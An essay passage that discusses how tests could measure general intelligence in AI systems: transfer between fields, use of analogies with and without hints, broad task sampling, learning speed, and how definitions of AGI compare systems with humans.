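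The gap in a person's ability between two fields often depends on how closely the fields are related, so it makes sense to ask about neighbouring specialties. Relatedness may be a poor guide for AI. In Epoch AI's data, benchmarks from the same category correlated only slightly more strongly than benchmarks from different ones. A model's weak points may depend more on the form of a task, such as its length or whether it involves images, than on the profession it belongs to. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) makes a similar distinction between well-specified tasks, on which AI can be superhuman, and open-ended situations with conflicting goals and incomplete information, in which the same system can be very brittle.

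Human specialisation shows that a system can excel in one field, do much worse in a related one, and still be intelligent. This doesn't mean that AI systems must have such gaps, and it doesn't tell us where any gaps would be.

### Tests that would suit each position

If Krakauer and colleagues are right, a test should measure how far learning one field reduces the practice needed to learn another. Suppose an AI system that starts with the customs law of an imaginary country needs 40 practice cases to apply it competently, while an identical copy that has already learned the country's tax law needs only 20. This 50% reduction is the share $s$ in the formula for the effort of learning several fields.

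Testers could also run the test with and without a hint, as in the radiation experiments. This would separate a system that can't use an idea from one that doesn't notice it is relevant. The problems would have to be new, since models have probably read about the general and the tumour. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) had people compare the story of the general with one about a fire chief who puts out a blaze with many small buckets of water from all sides, to encourage them to see what the two stories had in common. A tester could likewise measure how much a second example helps an AI system.

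On Kilov's view, a test should sample tasks from as many fields as possible and give full credit for correct answers, however the system produces them. But developers can build a module for every field on a published list, so the testers would need to keep some fields secret and include problems that combine several. A system of isolated modules, like Kilov's archipelago, could fail such a test, so the results would show whether it is as general as he claims.

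Goldfeder and colleagues propose measuring how quickly a system learns useful new tasks, including ones that no human can do. They consider this clearer than testing performance on an ever-growing list of tasks, but a test of learning also needs a steady supply of new tasks, as the history of ARC-AGI shows. Which system learns faster can also depend on the target accuracy. One system might reach 70% after ten hours of practice but never exceed 80%, while another takes 40 hours to reach 70% but gets to 95% after 100. The first is faster if the target is 70%, but only the second would reach a target of 90%. The proposal also leaves open how to decide which tasks are useful, so testers would still have to choose and weight them.

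No test could confirm Hassabis's claim about what a brain or a model could learn with unlimited time and memory, because any failure might only mean that it needed more of both. His practical definition of general intelligence, which Goldfeder and colleagues quote, is easier to test. It requires a system to do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". But Fletcher and Khan point out that definitions of this kind leave open whether the comparison is with the best human at each task, an average one or one chosen at random. If the comparison is with the best human at each task, no living person would meet the definition.
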